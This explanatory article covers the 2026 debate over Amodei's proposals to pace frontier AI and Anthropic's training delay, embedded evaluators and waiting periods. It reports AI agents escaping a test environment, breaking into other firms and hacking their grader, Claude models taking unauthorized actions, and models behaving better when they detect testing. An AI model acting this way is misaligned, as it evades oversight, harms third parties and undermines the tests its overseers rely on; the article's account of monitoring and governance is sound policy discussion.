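# The dispute over Anthropic's strategy after Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing AI

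## The events and the people in the dispute

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, helped found it on the theory that a careful developer can lead the rest of the industry towards safer practices. He expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and science and also thinks it could do great harm. On 30 November 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay in which he proposed laws to slow AI development and disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model.

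Writers on AI safety were already arguing about Anthropic by then. Some think the slowdown Amodei proposes is far too small. Others believe the company intends to race ahead and pause only near the end. There is also a separate dispute over whether Amodei would eventually let AI govern people. Much of the argument depends on which part of its work a company slows when it says it is slowing down.

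### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Its training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Engineers feed a vast quantity of text, code and other data through a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The result is a set of weights, and companies worry about theft because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

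A newly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then tunes it by training it on examples of good answers and on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that has to run. This teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The company's own staff start using it next, often well before anyone outside does. Customers get access last, at public release.

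The word "pause" is unclear unless it names the activity being paused, because a company can slow any one of these stages and leave the others alone. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, outsiders see three months of caution. But the company may have spent those months using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, in which case the next model arrives no later than it otherwise would have. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of that model but does little to slow research. Postponing pretraining leaves researchers free to keep experimenting. One of Amodei's proposals limits internal use through a fixed waiting period after training, during which the company may not use the new model to make future models more capable.

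Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Misalignment in a weak chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but the people in this dispute worry about misalignment in a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, because it might be impossible to correct. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list human extinction from misaligned superintelligence among the risks that many experts see, along with geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and go much further than Amodei by calling for an international agreement that halts dangerous advances in capability while leaving today's safe applications in use.

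Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI models to build better AI models, and it comes in degrees. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, quotes Amodei's description of the range in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In the mildest form, AI companies use models for tasks such as writing code to filter training data, which they have done for years. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI". He thinks AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

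People fear RSI because each model could shorten the work on the next. Capabilities could then grow very quickly (an intelligence explosion), and the people who study and test the models might not keep up. Amodei's favoured remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work has time to catch up.

### From the July letter to the White House Accord

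On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a leading rival of Anthropic, disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment. Once online, they broke into the systems of other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

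A week later, on 28 July, employees of the companies that build frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller firms. By 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter, it had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

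Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not say that it already was. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

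Amodei dropped this condition about six weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on the weekend of 12 September, he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

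His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

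The plan he attached had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, including in the training process itself. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever others did.
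2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, he noted, and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

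He also explained why he now favoured something he had thought made little sense in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning powerful ones, and compared the work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considered current models worth studying. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Several of his critics think the work will take far longer, and much of their disagreement with him follows from this.

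Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. An early objection came from outside the AI safety world, in Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while running the company that was winning.

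On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which more or less amounts to self-policing. The accord covers frontier AI in general, not only the superintelligence that safety writers fear, because Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

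Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment; an internal team checks that the monitoring works; an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again; and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, however, treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In his November essay, Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an outside audit could amount to much less than an assessor with an employee's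 access.

### Who is arguing

Much of the dispute has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum founded in 2009 whose members write long essays about reasoning and the dangers of AI. The rest has taken place in newsletters. Most of the writers know one another's work well, and they use jargon that outsiders find hard to understand.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Lifland co-wrote it and also wrote the group's reply to Amodei's second essay. The group wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, and would use the time to seek an international deal that includes China. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which includes a long weekly roundup of AI news. In the roundup *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends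 continue, but also might not. In his reply to Amodei, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he backs several of Amodei's legislative ideas but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he accuses the company of not acting as its leaders' stated beliefs would require. He argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because the race cannot be stopped has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances.

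Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and who also worked on *AI 2027*, is more sympathetic to a safety-minded company staying in the race. He too would prefer a global pause, but in *Against SURA* (2026) he defends keeping a backup plan in case that pause never happens. He also attacks the view that companies and employees must stop regardless of what rivals do, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, answered with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and defends pauses that a company would end if nobody followed.

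Two other LessWrong authors are relevant mainly for their posts. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous CA23 argues that the company's conduct suggests it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and pause only then. Connor Williams, a newsletter writer concerned with handover, the transfer of ultimate authority over humanity's future to AI, wrote *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026).

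### What came before the essay and what came after

In September, a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November, and Amodei spoke at the opening bell ceremony (pictured in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI*, 2026). Soares published his post the same day.

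Six days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases thought it should. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Amodei denied holding any such view the same day, calling the suggestion "absurd" in a post on X, which Castro (2026) quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Mills noted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that the share price fell below its first-day level that Wednesday.

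The second essay came out on the Monday, less than two weeks after the listing, as Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So many texts appeared in so few weeks that readers can easily mistake one for a reply to another.

| Date (2026) | Text or event | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October | Alexander criticises SURA | Calls for companies and staff to stop unilaterally |
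| 3 November | Irving defends conditional pauses | Alexander's post |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq; So8res (Soares) criticises the company | Statements by Anthropic's leaders |
| 25 November | Mills reports on handover; Amodei denies it | The denial answers the report |
| 29 November | CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy | The company's conduct up to then |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes the second essay | Continues his September essay |
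| 1 December | Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project | The second essay |
| 2 December | Mowshowitz replies | The second essay |
| 5 December | Williams disputes the denial | Amodei's statement of 25 November |

CA23's critique and Amodei's denial both came before the essay of 30 November, so neither is a response to it. CA23 published a day before Amodei made the training delay public, so anyone weighing the charge of racing has to consider the delay separately. Williams wrote after the essay but criticized the earlier denial.

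One passage in the essay looks like a reply to CA23. In it, Amodei insists that the "Race to the Top", his name for leading by example so that rivals adopt better safety practices, does not mean "rushing to build safe AI" before someone else builds unsafe AI. But Soares had made the same accusation before CA23's post, writing on 19 November that the heads of AI companies excuse themselves by promising to race more safely than their competitors.

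## What Amodei's second essay argues and proposes

Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic, and he recalls wondering whether to work in the field at all. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what the builders of AI, and the societies that govern it, choose to do. He disagrees with people who talked as if building AI meant rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Nobody can reduce the risk to zero, he writes, but the right choices can make it "very small".

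Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon, for instance, depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

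If the risk from AI depends on a company's choices, outsiders need to see those choices, so Amodei asks for risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company. Careful work takes time, so he also asks for a waiting period and for limits on how far capability may get ahead of safety. Because many companies can build powerful AI, one careful developer cannot make the total risk small. Amodei has long hoped that Anthropic's rivals would follow its example (his "Race to the Top"), but he now wants legal requirements too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He still rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

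Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his premise more than he argues for it. He calls it a theory of "operational excellence", on which competent work and moderate caution bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He grants that this is roughly true of today's systems, where safeguards solve most problems in practice. Superintelligence may be different. The risk could depend on people's choices even if no choice open to them in the next year or two would make it small. But most of the proposals do not depend on the optimistic half of the premise. Someone who thinks the danger is far greater than Amodei does has, if anything, more reason to want outside tests and a government that can stop a training run.

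### Assessments, tests and evaluators

Amodei calls the plan an early outline of possible legislation, with principles but no bill text yet. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

Under the principle of risk assessment, a company would have to assess a new frontier model when training begins and again when internal use begins. The assessment would cover alignment, security and monitoring (roughly, whether staff would notice the model misbehaving). The company would also have to publicly disclose any serious incident attributed to the model, but would share sensitive details only with independent evaluators or regulators.

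The main change is the timing of the assessments. Anthropic has long supported mandatory assessments for commercially released models, and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, is one of the templates Amodei wants to strengthen. But an assessment required only at public release does little about dangers that arise earlier. A model can go wrong inside the company, or have its weights stolen, before any customer uses it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were supposed to be confined to a test environment.

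Amodei's principle of testing and auditing would require government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models, so that the checking is not left to the companies. According to Parekh, the tests would cover risks in biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to national security. If a model presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release and could also stop the company from training it or using it internally. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

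If the government had no power over internal activity, a company could use a model it is barred from selling to help develop the model's successor. Anthropic had already asked for part of this power in an earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed letting the government prevent or discourage developers from deploying models that carried a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei now includes training as well. Because a government can license testers only if they exist, the earlier framework also called for governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure they have funding and enough access to the models.

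Amodei proposes requiring every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, which he had committed Anthropic to in September. They would work continuously, judging whether the company's safety practices are adequate and verifying that the practices operate as the company describes them. A tester who examines a model for a week can find out how it behaves under test conditions, but someone with roughly an employee's access can also find out whether the staff acted on the results. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds this the most familiar of the proposals because it resembles bank supervision. The government, rather than the evaluators, would have the power to block a model.

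The AI Futures Project supports all three requirements. Lifland also writes that the government should have the power to block models, including internal ones, but he doubts that a well-defined process can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. For example, if a model sometimes behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, the company might call this a quirk while an evaluator might call it a reason to stop, and no agreed measurement would settle the matter. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with the arrangement but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public's interest.

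### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Lawmakers would find it hard to decide what to ban, because outlawing every use of AI models to improve AI would include routine programming, but if they banned only full RSI, a company could come as close to it as it liked.

Amodei proposes a regulatory waiting period for each frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

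Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 March and the waiting period is 60 days. Until 30 April, the people designing the next model have to use older ones. The rule restricts only this use of the new model. In the meantime, safety researchers could study it and security staff could use it to look for vulnerabilities in the company's systems. Anthropic allows both under a 14-day version of the rule that it has adopted as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds that version almost too inadequate for words. The 60-day wait would not, by itself, stop the company from selling the model in March. To prevent the sale, a government would have to use its separate power to block releases.

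Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that operators lower to slow the reaction (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). If each new model must wait 60 days before it can help build a better one, a chain of models improving one another can pass through at most about six generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait, however fast the research itself becomes. The wait is a small part of the cycle while a new model takes many months to build, but it becomes a larger part as AI shortens the rest.

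Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period "substantially" at its own discretion, so Congress would not have to pass a new law each time the technology sped up. The agency could turn a brief wait into a long one if it were cautious, or leave it unchanged if it were hesitant to act.

The waiting period can start without anyone showing that a particular model is dangerous, which is an advantage over the power to block. But someone must decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company that improved its model through a series of small upgrades might argue that none of them qualified. Lifland's group supports the idea of a waiting period, and had written in favour of similar rules before the essay, but wants a longer one. It forecasts a delay of only a few months, even on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

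### Pacing by capability thresholds

In September, Amodei had mentioned two ways to slow frontier AI development across all companies. A government could cap the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the second approach, with a qualified agency in charge. According to Parekh, he prefers it because it rewards companies for making their models safer, whereas a cap only slows them down.

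An agency might, for example, set a threshold at the ability to break into well-defended computer networks. A company whose next model was likely to reach it would have to show that its safeguards against misuse were good enough and that the model's weights would be hard to steal. If the company failed to show this, the agency could stop it from training or deploying the model until it fixed the problem. Spending on safety would therefore let a company move faster. A simple cap, by contrast, would limit careful and careless companies of the same size equally.

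The agency could stop a training run because capability had got ahead of the safeguards, even if nobody could point to an imminent danger. This goes further than the power to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Parekh describes the two powers together as close to a "license to train". He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention. He also points out that a cap on computing power, unlike thresholds, would directly reduce demand for chips from companies such as Nvidia.

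Thresholds depend even more on judgement than the earlier proposals do. Before training starts there is no finished model to test, so an agency that wants to block the training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and then decide whether the safeguards are good enough for those abilities. The AI Futures Project prefers the cap on research computing.

### State laws, lawsuits and chips

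American states have passed AI safety laws while Congress has not, and politicians in Washington have argued for more than a year about "preemption", a federal law that stops states from making their own. In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to prevent state regulation without replacing it with federal rules, and Amodei publicly opposed them. He now argues that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress set a waiting period of 60 days, for example, California could demand 90. Amodei also offers his five principles as a model for state laws and for laws outside the United States.

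Mowshowitz agrees but would be stricter, allowing preemption only very narrowly, for the specific things that a federal law already covers. He sees more room for a single national rule on more ordinary questions, such as deepfakes, content labelling and child safety. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue instead that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Their concern has some force for the government's power to block training, because fifty authorities could reach different decisions about the same model. It has less force for a duty to disclose incidents, since a company can comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version.

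Amodei also wants to leave tort liability, which lets people sue whoever harmed them, as it is. An AI company would be responsible for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, and courts would divide responsibility according to fault. Complying with the new AI law would not be a sufficient defense by itself, so a developer would have a reason to address a danger it knows about even if the regulator has not thought of it.

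Amodei disagrees just as firmly with people who think lawsuits are enough on their own. Mowshowitz agrees with him, because the incentives "do not line up". A court usually awards damages after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore be a weak deterrent against an accident on the scale Amodei fears.

In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei answers the familiar objection that China would catch up if America slowed down by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The main way is export controls on advanced chips. If Chinese companies can buy fewer of these chips, American companies can slow down a little without losing their lead. Amodei backs three related bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz mentions them together with the NDAA, the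 annual defence bill to which members of Congress often attach other measures. Mowshowitz supports all three bills from what he knows of them, but says he has not read them in full.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes Amodei on chip controls and has disagreed with him about China all year. The controls are also the part of the plan that most clearly serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because they hinder foreign competitors and restrict Anthropic little. The waiting period serves that interest less clearly, because it restricts whichever company has the newest model most.

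### The reception in Washington and among rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but that the same rules would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building.

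If the law covers only companies at or near the frontier, most of those businesses would never have to comply. Sacks's argument is stronger for a company trying to join the frontier, which would bear the full cost of compliance before it had the revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. But this partly helps Sacks, because if small models are dangerous enough to regulate, small companies would bear the costs he describes.

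In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. Sacks was making a different objection at the time, that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). This is true, and by November Anthropic had postponed a training run without asking anyone. But the objection does not refute Amodei's point that only a law can bind the companies that would prefer not to slow down.

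*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits the White House better than it fits the other AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Neither statement amounts to support for Amodei's five principles. Investors seemed untroubled, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay.

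Within hours, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which closely resembles Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

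Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei's examples, by contrast, are mostly about building AI well, with good training, safeguards and tests. If Altman and Brockman are right, a company could do all of that and still need to stop at some level of capability.

The two plans differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI's proposal, as Parekh points out, includes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Altman and Brockman do suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and Amodei credits them for it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal is certainly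 open to that reading, because its limit loosens whenever OpenAI feels more confident and nobody outside the company checks it. However, OpenAI did disclose that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

To become law, any part of Amodei's plan would have to get through a divided government. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Two weeks before the essay, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill would have to survive a veto from the Trump administration, which favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so a law that lets an agency block training would need either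 many Republican votes or for President Trump to change his mind.

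## What Anthropic delayed and what it kept running

In the same essay, Amodei lists measures Anthropic has already taken on its own, without waiting for Congress. He calls them "first steps" and hopes to formalise them over time. The six-week training delay got most of the attention. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, applied the delay to the model itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, applied it to the company's "latest" model. A reader could easily conclude from either headline, mistakenly, that Anthropic had paused its next release.

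Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model, which had no release date. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers lost nothing they already had. The company's newest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and are still available.

Amodei also disclosed three measures that each stop a different activity: an earlier pause on releases, a limit on the internal use of one model, and a new waiting period.

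| Measure | What stopped | What continued | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of the next large training run | Smaller-scale research; sale of current models | January at the earliest, or later if safety and security progress falls short |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
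| Internal-use limit | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | More limited use, and testing | The results of further tests |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model; research with older ones | The fourteenth day after training |

### The postponed training run

Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, according to a passage from the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

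Working on security before the run makes sense because a company that trains first and strengthens its defences later leaves the new weights exposed in between. The timing matters less for alignment, since developers do much of that work while tuning the model after pretraining. But if they have better methods ready when the run ends, they will be less tempted to make do with the old ones.

Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research and development has continued and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Researchers usually test ideas on small models before a large run, so the January run may use a better recipe than the November run would have. Even so, Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

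Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company itself will judge whether it has met its new standard.

Amodei writes that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the delay. Incidents did prompt Anthropic to pause some training earlier in the year. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models involved were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. It also assigned pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job.

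Amodei's statement is about what triggered the later delay, not whether the year's incidents helped persuade Anthropic to raise its standard. They probably did, since in September he cited the break-in at Hugging Face as one reason he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

### Releases, internal use and the 14-day wait

The release pause concerned misuse by customers. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that check what people ask a model, or what it answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A pause on general release can still allow a limited one, and Axios noted in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as offering models to selected partners first. The pause seems to have ended by 9 November, when Fable 5.2 and Mythos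 5.2 came out.

Anthropic also limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. A misaligned model can also do damage inside the company, so better classifiers for customers would not have removed the need for this limit.

The 14-day wait is a short, voluntary version of the waiting period in Amodei's plan. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", in the words of the essay Häggström quotes, and ends after 14 days regardless of what the tests have found. If a model worried its testers on day 13, Anthropic could still use it to work on its successor on day 15, unless the company separately decided to hold the model back.

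The rule's effect depends largely on when Anthropic starts counting the 14 days. If it starts at the end of pretraining, some or all of that time could pass while engineers are still tuning the model, before it is much use to researchers. Starting at the end of tuning would give the rule more effect. Anthropic also has to decide which research is aimed at capabilities. For example, a new model that finds faults in training software helps both the people making models safer and those making them more capable.

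The next large model will not begin pretraining until January, so it may be months before anyone can judge how the experiment went, unless Anthropic decides that an upgrade to a current model counts.

### Moving staff and closing off computers

Anthropic has also reassigned some of its researchers. Rojas reports that in recent months it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This second group comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) and inference (running the finished model efficiently). These teams advance the frontier of AI, whereas the 150 engineers in the earlier episode came from product teams and had criteria for going back.

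RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, cites the transfers as evidence that Anthropic is doing more than delaying a training run. They do look like a sacrifice, since experienced frontier researchers are hard to replace. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has moved a tenth of its capabilities researchers or half, because they don't know how large the teams were.

By early September, Anthropic had already cut off most outbound internet traffic by default from the computing clusters where it trains and tests models, according to Fortune (2026). An agent that escapes its test environment should now have far fewer ways to reach other companies' systems, and stolen model weights are harder to send out. Anthropic has also added a program that scans a model's actions as it works. If the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the program blocks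 the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures don't stop research, though they may make some of it less convenient.

### The embedded evaluators at work

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work, which includes assessing alignment, testing safeguards and attacking models to find their weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

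Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, which is awkward because the evaluation is meant to be independent. The company admits this, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. By 15 December, the company aims to propose how governments could support evaluators.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has a different arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names a third evaluator, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

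Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to a report in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

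METR published two reports on 5 November based on this kind of access. The work ran from 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain enough that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

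The public cannot check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

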